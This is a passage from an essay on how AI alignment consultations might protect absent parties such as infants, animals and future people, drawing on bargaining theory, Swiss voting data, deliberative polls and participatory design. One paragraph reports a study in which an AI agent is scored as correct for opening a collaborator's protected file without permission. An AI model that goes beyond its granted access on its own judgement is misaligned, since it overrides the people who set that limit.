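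If the calculation includes a woman who loses 100 when the tool allows the edits and gains 100 when it refuses them, max-min favours refusing, which protects her. But max-min can favour the people who want to use her photo if the calculation leaves her out.

### The participation alignment externality

The same paper defines a *participation alignment externality*, which measures how one person's participation affects another's welfare. The developer compares a model trained on everyone's data with one trained without person $n$, and asks how person $m$ fares under each:

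$$\Gamma_{n,m} = U_m(\hat\theta) - U_m(\hat\theta_{-n})$$

$U_m$ is person $m$'s welfare, $\hat\theta$ is the model trained on everyone and $\hat\theta_{-n}$ is the model trained without $n$. A negative number means $n$'s participation made $m$ worse off. The weighted sum of these effects over all the other participants is $n$'s total effect on them.

In economics, the standard example of an externality is a factory whose smoke drifts over its neighbours. The measure can miss harm to outsiders because the total includes only people whose preferences the developer has recorded. If one user's ratings push the model towards edits that nine other users enjoy, his total is positive and excludes the women in the photos. The formula would work for one of these women if someone estimated her preferences and added them to the data, but that person would be her stand-in.

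The measure can even count against the people a developer is trying to protect. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that when a floor protects someone, including that person appears to make everyone else much worse off, because the others would do better without the floor. They also describe a rule that limits how much worse off any participant may make the others. On a panel with one children's advocate, such a rule could reduce the advocate's relative influence because she was changing the outcome.

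### Bargaining under a threat

Participants could also negotiate. Arbital's account of coherent extrapolated volition refers to a scheme that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for people unsure which ethical theory is correct. Everyone has a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and a delegate who cares intensely about one question can use most of her influence on it. Yudkowsky hoped this would protect animals, because once an advanced AI could supply people with almost anything, few would gain much from hurting animals, so a small but determined minority should be able to prevent it. The scheme would amplify participants' concern for those who are absent, which is one of the few ways a rule can help them.

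Delegates also need some idea of what happens if they don't reach a deal. In Bostrom's version, they negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote and each delegate had some chance of deciding everything. The lottery never takes place, but the prospect of it determines what each delegate will accept. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, argues that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer.

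He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment possible. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless they get something better. The heretics' delegates must treat the threat as real because the rules require them to assume that a few votes might win. So they offer a deal in which nearly everyone votes for a lesser punishment. The fanatics' delegates accept because they prefer a near-certain lesser punishment to a tiny chance of the greatest one. The parliament then votes by a huge majority for a punishment that falls on almost everyone it represents.

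In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection and illustrated it with numbers. Suppose that 1% of people are trolls who, if the lottery picked one of them, would create a future worth −100 to everyone else. Any other winner would create a future worth +1. For the majority, the lottery is worth

$$0.01 \times (-100) + 0.99 \times 1 = -0.01$$

A future in which the trolls use all the world's resources as they like, but leave everyone else alone, is worth 0 to the other 99%. They would concede all the resources to get it, because 0 is better than −0.01.

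Even if the trolls were only half a percent of the population, they could still demand about half of what the future offers, because the lottery would be worth 0.495 to everyone else. If they could create a future worth −1,000, about one troll per thousand people would be enough to take everything. Cederborg expects that a very capable AI could devise punishments far worse than that, which is why his fanatics can be so few and why the heretics end up accepting actual suffering.

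Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start negotiations from this lottery. But Cederborg points out that without it, any united majority, however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

The heretics at least have delegates, who trade their votes for a lesser punishment. An infant or a pig without a delegate has no votes to trade, so the delegates can agree on something that hurts her without offering her anything in return. Her suffering affects the deal only if one of them cares about it.

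### Cederborg's repair

Cederborg would let people influence which wishes about them the AI takes into account. A preference about Steve counts only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if he approves of the AI counting it. The same rule applies to everyone the AI represents. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve is not concern for him, and he would not approve of the AI counting it, so the AI ignores it and their threat disappears. The rule is less strict than Dworkin's filter because it keeps benevolent wishes about other people.

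The rule works quite well for a six-month-old who is among the people represented. She cannot approve of anything, so only concern for her well-being counts, which includes her parents' wish for her safety but not a stranger's wish to hurt her. The rule's wording doesn't cover animals, so someone would have to extend it before it could apply to a pig. It could cover people not yet born in the same way, if the designers decided to include them.

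The word "about" is harder to apply. A participant who wants erotica without an age check has a preference about her own reading, not about any child, so Cederborg's rule does not exclude it. Most harm to absent parties is a side effect of preferences like this one. A designer could treat any preference that affects a child as being about that child, but then almost every preference would be about almost everyone, and a single person could block most decisions.

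People also disagree about what counts as concern. A fanatic may sincerely believe that making a heretic suffer is for the heretic's own good because it will save his soul. Steve could dispute that, but an infant could not, so somebody else would have to judge whether the adults around her were being kind.

The rule has a further problem when protecting one person means restraining another. In the earlier example, a violent husband is looking for his wife. A neighbour's wish that the AI should stop him is about him as well as her, but it is not concern for his well-being, and he will not approve of it. Read strictly, the rule would discard that wish and leave the woman less protected. A sensible designer would make an exception for stopping people from harming others, but would then need a separate account of harm, which the rule had seemed to make unnecessary.

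Cederborg presents the repair as a large family of possible designs rather than a finished design. It removes the fanatics' threat under any ordinary reading of its terms. It would also let the woman in the photo refuse on her own behalf, as long as the AI treated the user's wish as being about her.

### When most people want the harm

On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes a "selfish bastards" problem, in which too few participants care about the absent people to protect them. The worry is that people's extrapolated wishes might allow them to create artificial people and hurt them. In his version, 90% of humanity would enjoy this so much that a strongly opposed minority would lose even in the parliament. The artificial people would have no delegates because they would not exist yet.

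In his staged fallback, described earlier, the project's contributors can approve or reject the result but cannot amend it, which limits their temptation to rewrite the future to suit themselves. Each contributor's wishes count in proportion to their contribution. Contributors must also ignore whether the next stage might turn out better for them, so that they reject a plan only if it is too horrible to allow, not just because they would prefer something else.

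The second stage leaves out wishes that would show no concern for others. Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in this, because someone who thinks the powerful may ignore everyone else cannot reasonably complain when the contributors ignore him.

However, the filter at this stage removes only people who would care about nobody else. Someone may be considerate towards other human beings and still see nothing wrong with hurting artificial people, as many slave owners were considerate towards their neighbours. The filter might well leave this person's wishes in, and the artificial people would then depend on the contributors, who are in effect their stand-ins.

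A yes-or-no check would also suit an ordinary consultation. When OpenAI's staff reviewed the results of their survey, they could adopt, defer or drop each proposal separately, which left plenty of room for the company's own preferences. Reviewers who could only accept or reject the whole package would have less room to follow their own preferences. But they might approve a package that was good for most people and terrible for a few, because they couldn't remove the harmful part.

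### AI representatives that bargain

Researchers have begun to test AI delegates on much smaller questions. In the study mentioned earlier, Anthis and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, first asked agents representing simulated people to draft policies on governing large groups of AI agents. The agents agreed at the first opportunity in every discussion, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. To create conflict, the researchers then asked the agents to divide a fixed budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance. The researchers started 6,000 of these discussions and dropped 53 in which a model refused to discuss biological research, leaving 5,947.

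They measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the represented person wanted. If she wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the match is 80 out of 100.

People gained influence by telling an agent to write more or cooperate less, and also by asking for specific numbers. Asking for those numbers plainly worked better than exaggerating. Agents did better if they spoke later or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the other four models. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference. So in these discussions, someone could gain influence over the budget through persistence, a later turn to speak or a better model, without having a better argument.

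The 746 human participants each tried three processes. On average, they rated joining the discussion themselves 7.6 out of 10, sending an agent 6.9, and giving their views to a single AI model 6.1. About 80% were moderately or extremely worried that people might manipulate such a system. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled", and people whose agents were less cooperative liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves. If users can choose how their agents behave, many will probably make them pushy.

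These experiments did not include an agent for anyone who was absent, and dividing a budget is a milder conflict than deciding whether to allow fake nudes. Even so, the results suggest what could go wrong for an agent representing an absent person. Each agent began by interviewing the person it represented. An infant can't be interviewed, so the company would have to write the instructions for the infant's agent. Companies usually want their models to be polite and accommodating. An agent with those instructions would tend to concede to agents whose users had told them not to compromise, and the infant could not complain afterwards. The company could let the infant's agent speak last and have it ask for specific numbers, but the other users could learn to ask for numbers too.

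## Will participants or stand-ins protect the absent?

No voting rule can protect an infant unless a participant cares about her or somebody has the job of speaking for her. Most evidence on how well either safeguard works comes from outside AI. Citizens have often voted on the rights of neighbours who had no vote, and several countries have appointed officials to speak for children or people not yet born.

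### How voters treat people without a vote

For decades, most Swiss municipalities let their citizens vote on which foreign residents could become Swiss. Applicants, who had no vote themselves, needed at least 12 years' residence and had to pass background checks and an interview first. Most municipalities voted by a show of hands at a citizens' assembly, but a few sent out leaflets describing each applicant and held a secret ballot.

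Hainmueller and Hangartner (*Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, 2013) compared the leaflets with the ballot results and found that an applicant's country of origin mattered most. People from Turkey or the former Yugoslavia got about 40% more "no" votes than similar applicants from northern or western Europe, while language skills made almost no difference. Yet in a 2008 poll, 88% of Swiss voters said naturalisation should not depend on country of origin, according to Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013). The poll was national, while the ballots took place in only a few municipalities in earlier years, so these were mostly different people. Even so, if a company asks whether its model should treat everyone fairly, most people will probably say yes, and the company should not use that answer to predict how participants will vote on a particular group.

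In July 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled against the secret ballots because rejected applicants had a right to appeal and so had to be given reasons, which a secret ballot does not provide. After another ruling and new cantonal laws, about 600 municipalities had to hand these decisions to their elected councils.

Hainmueller and Hangartner used this as a natural experiment in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* They followed 1,360 municipalities from 1991 to 2009 and compared naturalisation rates before and after the switch away from direct votes, allowing for national trends. Under direct votes, about 2% of eligible foreigners became citizens each year. The switch raised that rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60%. They estimate that, over five years, about 12,000 people gained citizenship who would not have done so under direct votes.

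Other explanations are unlikely. Applications took three to five years to reach a vote, so immigrants could not have applied in response to the change. The municipalities that switched had shown no unusual trend in the five years before. Foreigners married to Swiss citizens could apply through a federal office instead, and their naturalisation rate did not change.

Hainmueller and Hangartner think councillors approved more applicants than voters had because councillors had to give reasons that a court might review. The councillors were probably not much more tolerant than the people who had elected them. A voter could reject a fluent, well-settled applicant out of dislike for Yugoslavs, but a councillor had to find a lawful ground. Naturalisations rose most where the anti-immigration Swiss People's Party was strong and hardly at all where it was weak, which fits this explanation. Of 37 municipal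 secretaries who suggested a cause, 25 said the duty to justify rejections played a major role. But nobody measured the councillors' private views, so greater tolerance may account for part of the rise.

An AI company could similarly require its staff to explain in writing, before adopting a demand that affects outsiders, why the outsiders should bear the burden. But the Swiss councillors' reasons mattered because a rejected applicant could challenge them in court. A baby cannot appeal, so somebody would need the right to appeal for her.

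The evidence from American ballots is more mixed. *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote* (Gamble, 1997) examines more than three decades of initiatives and referendums on matters such as housing, school desegregation and gay rights. Voters approved over three-quarters of the initiatives that restricted civil rights, but only a third of all initiatives and popular referendums.

Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, objected that research of this kind looks only at the measures most likely to hurt minorities. They used exit polls on 51 California propositions between 1978 and 2000 to estimate how often an otherwise typical voter from each group ended up on the winning side:

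| Voter | All propositions | Propositions aimed at minorities |
|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 71% |
| Black | 60% | 64% |
| Asian American | 60% | 56% |
| Latino | 59% | 40% |

Fewer than 5% of California's propositions were aimed at minorities, so Latino voters' heavy losses on those propositions barely affect the overall average, and both findings can be true. A Latino voter might win on several routine bond measures and lose on Proposition 187, which denied social services to illegal immigrants and their children. The average counts each of those votes equally. OpenAI's headline figure for agreement with its Model Spec has the same weakness, since it could include a few questions on which an absent party has a lot to lose.

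Hajnal and colleagues also counted only people who voted, so their exit polls could not include the children who stood to lose services under Proposition 187. Those children were protected by the courts, which struck the measure down, rather than by the vote.

Neither American study shows what legislatures would have decided on the same questions. State legislatures passed almost all the segregation laws of the American South, so politicians are not reliably kinder than voters. The Swiss evidence is stronger because it compares voters and politicians making the same kind of decision, and it suggests that politicians treat outsiders better when they have to answer to a court.

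### What a weekend of discussion changes

Participants might be more considerate if they had time to think and talk. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey a representative sample, bring people together for a weekend to talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In one 2007 poll, 255 Bulgarians discussed policy towards the Roma, a poor and widely disliked minority. Beforehand, 43% thought the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods. According to *Deliberative Poll Supports Integration of the Roma in Bulgarian Society*, far fewer thought so afterwards.

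*Intergroup Contact in Deliberative Contexts* (Kim, Fishkin and Luskin, 2018) examined whether the presence of Roma participants mattered by comparing non-Roma participants whose small groups included Roma with those whose groups did not. It made the same kind of comparison for a 2001 poll on reconciliation with Aboriginal Australians. The Australian organisers had randomly assigned about half of the 339 non-Aboriginal participants to mixed groups. The Bulgarian comparison is weaker because only 41 of the 230 non-Roma participants were in groups without Roma.

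The researchers scored support for each policy from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Extra support in mixed groups |
|---|---|
| Help with housing for Roma | 0.10 |
| Formal acknowledgement of wrongs done to Aboriginal people | 0.08 |
| Government assistance to Aboriginal people | 0.03 (not significant) |
| More teaching about Aboriginal history | 0.01 (not significant) |

The null results may reflect a ceiling, because support for teaching Aboriginal history had reached 0.94 by the end of the weekend. Kim and colleagues also found that mixed groups made people more aware of Aboriginal disadvantage. This awareness was associated with more support for all three Australian policies, while knowing more facts about Aboriginal history was not. A briefing pack about children's use of chatbots might therefore do less than hoped if participants learn the facts without seeing how much worse off the children could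 be.

Most of the change did not depend on who was in the room. Average support for formal acknowledgement rose from 0.57 to 0.72 over the Australian weekend, an increase nearly twice as large as the difference between mixed and unmixed groups. Discussion may therefore help people who cannot attend. But the minority's situation was central to the agenda of these polls, whereas a consultation about erotica could last a whole weekend without anyone mentioning children. Another limitation is that the researchers measured opinions immediately after two days of civil discussion.

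A company seeking public input on its photo tool could invite women whose pictures strangers have sexualised. They can't speak for every future victim, but they can describe what happened to them, and such accounts seem to be what moves people. This approach doesn't work for animals such as pigs, which can't describe what happened to them.

### What people think welfare claimants want

Concern is less useful when people misjudge what would help. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan tested this with a choice governments already face. An AI program can decide benefit claims faster than a public servant, but it may wrongly reject more people.

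In the American study, the AI saved between one and six weeks of an eight-week wait and made between 5% and 30% more false rejections. Combining these gave 36 trade-offs. Participants rated each from 0 (they definitely wanted a public servant to decide) to 100 (they definitely wanted the AI to decide). Some answered for themselves. Others had to answer as members of the other group, so people who received no benefits answered as claimants, and claimants as taxpayers. The British study used 20 trade-offs and a real benefit, Universal Credit.

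| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, about 20% claimants | 1,462, about 48% claimants |
| Claimants' own ratings of the AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not significant) |

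*False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024) first reported these two studies, which had 2,449 participants in total. In the American study, non-claimants' error was about as large as the real gap between the groups, so on average they expected claimants to feel roughly as they did. British non-claimants did a little better, closing about a quarter of the gap.

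The British participants also earned a bonus for accuracy, but only three pence for each guess within five points of the other group's average, up to 60 pence. A larger bonus might have made them try harder. It is more worrying that Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits, knew current claimants or expected to claim soon. A company might look for qualifications like these in a stand-in.

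The published version adds a third study, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Speed mattered about half as much to claimants as to non-claimants, and non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy. Claimants judged non-claimants' interest in speed fairly well but underestimated their interest in accuracy, so the difference between the groups is less clear here than in Britain.

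Errors of four to six points on a 100-point scale are modest, but they matter because they lean the same way as the majority's preference. A government that followed average opinion would favour the AI more than claimants do, and a sympathetic non-claimant trying to correct this might err in the same direction. Dong and colleagues recommend involving claimants directly, which is the obvious remedy for people who can answer.

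People who speak for someone else often get that person's wishes wrong, even when they know the person well. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which relatives or other representatives predicted what medical treatment a patient would want. The patients could still speak for themselves, so the researchers could check the predictions. The representatives were right 68% of the time, and they did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. An adult's relatives can also draw on years of conversation, which nobody has had with a newborn. But an infant's stand-in mostly needs to judge what is good for her, and it is easier to know that a baby should not be in pain than whether an old man would accept a ventilator.

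### Officials who speak for the absent

A *children's commissioner* speaks for children in general, while parents and court-appointed guardians speak for particular children. That makes a commissioner the closer model for an AI consultation, where nobody knows which child will be affected. England has had one since 2005. In April 2025 the commissioner, Rachel de Souza, called for a ban on apps that generate fake nudes, after girls told her office that they were afraid to post photos of themselves. That December the government said it would ban such apps. Her office could gather this evidence because teenagers can describe their fears, but for babies it has to rely on doctors, parents and research.

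Offices for future generations have been harder to sustain. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could in practice delay bills by asking for time to comment on them. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another. Hungary's commissioner, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints and intervene against environmental damage, but within four years the government had merged the job into the general ombudsman's office. The politicians who closed these offices had found them a nuisance, and future people could not protest.

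Wales has kept its post of future generations commissioner, which it created by law in 2015. The commissioner can review public bodies and make recommendations but cannot veto their plans. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a motorway around Newport, which the Welsh government dropped in 2019. The first minister gave cost and environmental damage as his reasons, so it is hard to tell how much her opposition mattered. An AI company choosing powers for a children's advocate would face the same problem, because an advocate who could block a product would be useful to children, but the company would have a strong reason to abolish the post.

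### Giving future people a negotiator

Researchers in Japan have tried including stand-ins in the group that decides. Their approach, *future design*, asks some participants to act as members of a later generation. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested it in a laboratory experiment in 2017. Groups of three could choose an option that paid them more but reduced what the next group could earn, or one that paid them less and left the next group's prospects intact. Each group divided its money among its members. The groups played in sequence, so the later generations were real people whose possible earnings depended on earlier groups' choices.

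Among ordinary groups, 28% chose the option that spared the next group. When the experimenters asked one of the three members to speak for later generations, 60% of groups chose it. This simple change made a large difference, but two in five of those groups still took the extra money.

The town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, tried a version with residents in 2015. Some groups planned for the town as it was, while others imagined themselves living there in 2060. The groups then negotiated a joint plan, and more than half of the agreed measures came from those who had imagined living in 2060.

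Everyone in the laboratory knew that the next group wanted money. The experiment therefore shows that a spokesperson can make people attend to an interest they already understand, but not that a spokesperson can discover an unfamiliar one. The people of 2060 may care about things that nobody in Yahaba thought of in 2015. Some participants may also have acted generously because they could guess what the organisers hoped to see.

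The simplest way to apply this idea to a consultation on AI would be to ask one member of every discussion group to speak for the children who might use the chatbot. The result would depend partly on luck, since that member might be a paediatric nurse or someone who had not met a child in years. But the subject would at least come up in every group, which it did not in OpenAI's survey.

### When parents and autistic people disagree

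Stand-ins who are loving and well informed can still want something that the people they represent oppose. Bob and Suzanne Wright, whose grandson is autistic, founded the American charity Autism Speaks in 2005. For years it described autism mainly as a tragedy for families and raised money to find a cure. In 2009 it released a video, *I Am Autism*, in which a menacing voice promises to ruin parents' marriages and finances. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, an organisation run by autistic people, led protests against it. Instead of a cure, many of the network's members wanted help with work, housing and communication, and an end to fundraising that presented them as a catastrophe. Autism Speaks withdrew the video and in 2016 removed the word "cure" from its mission statement.

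The disagreement has also reached the courts. The Judge Rotenberg Center, a residential school in Massachusetts, has used electric shocks to stop some disabled residents from hurting themselves or others. People who had received the shocks described them as torture. Former residents and autistic self-advocates campaigned against the shocks, and the Food and Drug Administration banned them in 2020. Parents of residents said that nothing else had kept their children safe. The school and an association of residents' parents sued to overturn the ban, and won in 2021. Congress changed the law the following year so that the agency could try again to ban the shocks.

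Some parents have a serious objection to always letting autistic adults speak for autistic children. Parents in the National Council on Severe Autism argue that articulate campaigners overlook their children. A man who writes articles and testifies before Congress shares a diagnosis with a teenager who cannot speak and bites through his own skin, but their needs may have little in common. Both sides can claim to know the teenager's interests, the parents from living with him and the autistic adults from having been autistic children, and he cannot settle the argument.

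Attempts to let people who cannot take part give their own views have sometimes made matters worse. In *facilitated communication*, a helper steadies a non-speaking person's hand as they type. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues tested 12 people who used the method, sometimes showing the helper and the typist different pictures. In those trials the typed answer never named the typist's picture and often named the helper's. The helpers were sincere and did not know they were writing the messages.

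A consultation that affects people who cannot speak should hear from more than one kind of stand-in. If a parent and an autistic adult disagree about whether a chatbot should report a child's distress to his family, the company learns that the answer is uncertain, which it would not have learned from either of them alone.

### Who can appoint a stand-in, and who can dismiss one?

Voters authorise a member of parliament by electing her, and she is accountable to them because they can vote her out. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin thought that we can't learn from either fact what a representative should do between elections. She argued that representing people means acting in their interests while being responsive to them. A representative who goes against their wishes owes them a good explanation. This assumes that the people represented can form wishes and judge the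 explanation. Pitkin distinguished representing people from merely taking care of them, and on her account an infant's stand-in is mostly taking care of the infant.

A politician who misjudges what her constituents want can correct her mistake when they complain. An infant may cry when her stand-in misjudges what is good for her, but she cannot say that the company's new policy is the reason, so the stand-in can go on being wrong for years without anyone noticing.

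The political theorist Michael Saward treats representation as a claim to speak for others, which people can make whether or not they were elected. He cites the singer Bono, who said in 2004 that he represented many Africans who had no voice, and admitted that they hadn't asked him to. Saward considers such a claim legitimate when the people it concerns accept it. Many of the Africans Bono meant could have told a journalist whether they accepted his. Infants and future people can't do that, so an advocate who claims to speak for them has to convince someone else, usually the public or the company that pays her. Neither can easily tell if she is wrong, and the company may prefer an advocate who rarely objects.

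Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, uses the term *gyroscopic* representation for representatives who need little supervision because they already want what their constituents want. It suits absent parties better than the threat of dismissal, which they cannot use. In a 1999 article, Mansbridge also argued that shared experience matters most when a group's interests are not yet clearly formed, because a representative from the group can respond to a new question as other members might. A young adult who grew up talking to chatbots would be a good choice for this reason, although the findings on welfare claimants suggest that past experience may not be enough.

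Somebody still has to choose an advocate with the right convictions. In England the education secretary appoints the children's commissioner and must by law involve children in the appointment, but only as far as the secretary thinks fit. An AI company could let older children help choose the advocate for younger ones. It could also let an outside body appoint the advocate for a fixed term with a guaranteed budget, so that the company could not dismiss an advocate for being inconvenient.

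Some people who cannot take part now could later judge how well their advocates represented them. If a company lets users alter an eight-year-old's photo, researchers could ask her ten years later, as an adult, whether her advocate protected what mattered to her. Her answer would come too late to help her but might improve the advice that the next group of children gets. Researchers can never ask pigs, and by the time someone born in 2150 can answer, the advocate and probably the company will be gone.

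### AI models as stand-ins

An AI model could cheaply represent an absent party in every discussion. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems should aim for decisions that everyone affected would agree to under ideal conditions. Gathering all those people is usually impossible, so the system would approximate their agreement. It would follow a rule in familiar, low-stakes cases and use *virtual bargaining* in unusual or important ones, simulating a negotiation among the people affected, including those it could not reach.

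One way to score an arrangement $x$ is to multiply everyone's gains:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x)$$

Here $\Delta u_i(x)$ is how much person $i$ gains compared with no agreement. Multiplying these gains favours arrangements in which everyone gets something. If two people split ten units, a split of 5 and 5 gives 5 × 5 = 25, while 9 and 1 gives 9 × 1 = 9.

The formula needs a further condition to protect anyone. Suppose a user gains 5 from editing a photo of two women, each of whom loses 10. Multiplying gives $5 \times (-10) \times (-10) = 500$, so the edit scores well even though it harms both women. Bargaining theory avoids this by ruling out any arrangement that leaves somebody worse off than no agreement, and Levine and colleagues define a contract as something that benefits everyone who joins it. This condition gives each woman a veto if the system includes her in the negotiation.

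Like the children's advocates' veto described earlier, this veto protects a child only if the chatbot refuses to write erotica by default. If it already writes erotica for anyone, any adult who dislikes age checks can veto adding them. The company chooses the default, often just by launching a product.

Levine and colleagues tested virtual bargaining on 240 invented cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it cannot contact. Following the usual rule was right in the easy cases, but in the hard ones breaking it would benefit everybody, including the person it protected. Models that had to follow rules did poorly on the hard cases. Models that simulated a negotiation answered nearly all cases correctly, though they used far more computation. A prompt that let the model choose its method got most of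 the benefit with less computation.

"Correctly" here means that the model's answers matched the researchers' own. The researchers also designed the stories, which contained most of the information a model needed to work out who would gain or lose. They did not ask any real collaborator whether he minded someone opening his file. The experiment shows that models can reason from an absent person's interests when they have information about those interests.

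In a 2025 paper, Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson compared four language models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. When asked to answer as a member of a group, such as a blind person, the models often gave answers closer to what outsiders imagine members would say than to what members actually said. The models also made the members of each group sound too alike. An AI standing in for welfare claimants could therefore repeat the mistake that non-claimants made in Dong and colleagues' studies, with no claimant present to correct it.

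More personal information makes AI stand-ins more accurate, up to a point. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as the people themselves did when they retook it two weeks later. The following year, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing people with their AI "digital twins" across 19 new studies. The twins' answers correlated with the real people's at only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, who are the least likely to need a stand-in.

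Newer models would probably do better on all these tests. But each test checks a simulation against real people's answers, and a six-month-old can't give any. Better models may produce more persuasive speeches on her behalf without being any more accurate about her.

Wheeler and colleagues found out who was writing the messages in facilitated communication by giving the helper and the typist different information. A company could run a similar, partial check on an AI agent that represents an infant. It could run the agent several times with the same facts about infants but different instructions, some from its product team and some from a children's charity. If the agent recommends strict age checks under one set of instructions and none under the other, its position comes from whoever wrote them. A consistent position could still be wrong, since every run relies on the same underlying model.

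Using the agent to find objections would be safer than using it to cast votes. If its objection is that toddlers often use a parent's unlocked phone, researchers can check whether that is true. They can also observe how toddlers behave with the product, measure sleep or distress, and ask paediatricians what the results mean. The infant's own reactions would then count as evidence, even though she cannot say what she wants.

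## What has participatory design learned from work with people whose interests clash?

Participatory design means building technology with the people it will affect. Its practitioners have spent about fifty years working with people who want different things, such as employers and employees, and more recently with men who have abused their partners. They have had to decide who takes part and what each participant may change.

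### Taking the weaker side

Participatory design developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when employers were bringing in computers to plan and time their employees' work. Ehn, in *Scandinavian Design*, recalls that he and his fellow researchers deliberately sided with the workers and their unions rather than trying to weigh everyone's wishes equally, because managers already controlled the money and the technology. The researchers rejected the idea that conflicts at work are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up.

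Their DEMOS project began in 1975 and worked with unions at four Swedish workplaces, including a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The state railway wanted to introduce a system that would split the shop's repairs into tiny timed steps, such as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Management set up project groups and gave the union at least one seat in each. Ehn judges that the union's chances of influencing the plans through these groups were "more or less illusory". The groups discussed technical details while management and its consultants went on developing the system, and the basic question of how the shop should plan its work was never on the agenda.

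In March 1976 the union started its own investigation, with 14 members. At first it asked the DEMOS researchers only to check the system's timings, but together they decided that the more serious threat was to the workers' skills. The union concluded that the system had to stop until the two sides reached an agreement about it, and management accepted this. Repair workers then drew up an alternative in which teams planned their own work and everyone learned every task. The union later demanded that the employer pay for such independent investigations as part of the cost of any new system.

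Ehn concluded that taking part in design is not enough for the weaker side, which first needs to build up its own knowledge separately. Swedish law also helped somewhat from 1977 by requiring employers to negotiate with the union before making major changes, although employers kept the final decision if the talks failed.

UTOPIA, which started in 1981, went further and worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union to design new tools for laying out newspaper pages. The researchers' diagrams of information flows meant little to the graphic workers. The project made progress when the researchers built mock-ups on which the workers could lay out pages and show what they knew. The supplier later ran short of money and sold the system to a company interested mainly in image processing. Ehn also worried that the interests of graphic workers and journalists clashed, so siding with "the workers"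 still left the question of which workers to support. The union spoke for its members, who did not include the people in the newspapers' photographs.

Many later designers kept the workshops and mock-ups but dropped the unions. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how large American companies took up participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products at lower cost. Users contributed their knowledge, but the companies did not have to give them anything in return. Bødker, in *Creating Conditions for Participation*, complains that people often discuss participation as researchers' access to users, and asks for more attention to the terms on which users take part. The AI companies' surveys are closer to the American version, because the companies write the questions and decide what to do with the answers.

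### Finding the people who never touch the product

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the 1990s, considers the indirect stakeholders mentioned earlier as well as *direct stakeholders*, who use a system or its output. Doctors and nurses are direct stakeholders in an electronic medical records system, while a patient who never uses it is an indirect stakeholder, even though the record is about her. The terms describe roles, so a nurse who falls ill is also an indirect stakeholder.

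A designer can therefore identify roles without knowing who fills them. For each use of the product, she asks whose information goes in, who will see the output, and who would suffer if somebody misused it or everybody started using it. Then she lists what people in each role stand to gain or lose. For the photo tool, the roles would include the people in the photos, the children and employers who might come across the results, and the moderators who have to look at them.

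Such a list can soon include almost everyone, the same problem Goodin found with the all-affected principle. Friedman and her colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, giving priority to people whom the system affects strongly and to large groups whom it affects somewhat. This rule is vague, but it puts the woman in the photo near the top and leaves out the man who merely dislikes knowing such pictures exist.

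They also showed why it matters to ask both groups. In a study published in 2006, they displayed live video of a university plaza on a large screen in an office. They surveyed 750 people crossing the plaza and interviewed 120 others, some as watchers in the office and some as passers-by. Most people wanted some privacy even in a public place. More women than men had concerns, and the women were equally concerned whether they were watching or being watched, while the men's answers differed between the two roles. A company that had interviewed only the men in the office would have underestimated the objections among people in the plaza.

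Value sensitive design counts infants among the people affected by a chatbot that writes erotica, but it gives less guidance on who should speak for them and how much their interests should weigh against the users'.

### Designing with men who abused their partners

*Fragments of the Past* (Bellini, Wilson and Smeddinck, 2021) describes a ten-month project with 18 men on programmes for perpetrators of domestic violence in the north of England, and with six staff of the charity that ran the programmes. Unlike most design projects, it involved participants with a history of violence towards the people it was meant to protect. Men who lose the support of their group when a programme ends are more likely to become violent again. The researchers wanted to find out whether ten of the men, who were near the end of their programme, could use technology to support the other eight, who had just started.

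The ten men had real influence over the design. Some owned no smartphone, so the group avoided screens. They wanted a scrapbook with recorded messages, but the charity could not afford to build one, so they chose a cheaper device from three that the lead researcher showed them. It plays a recording when someone holds a tagged object over it. The men picked five moments in their own change to describe, such as "First Impressions" and "Opening Up", and made 88 objects, including comics, letters and collages.

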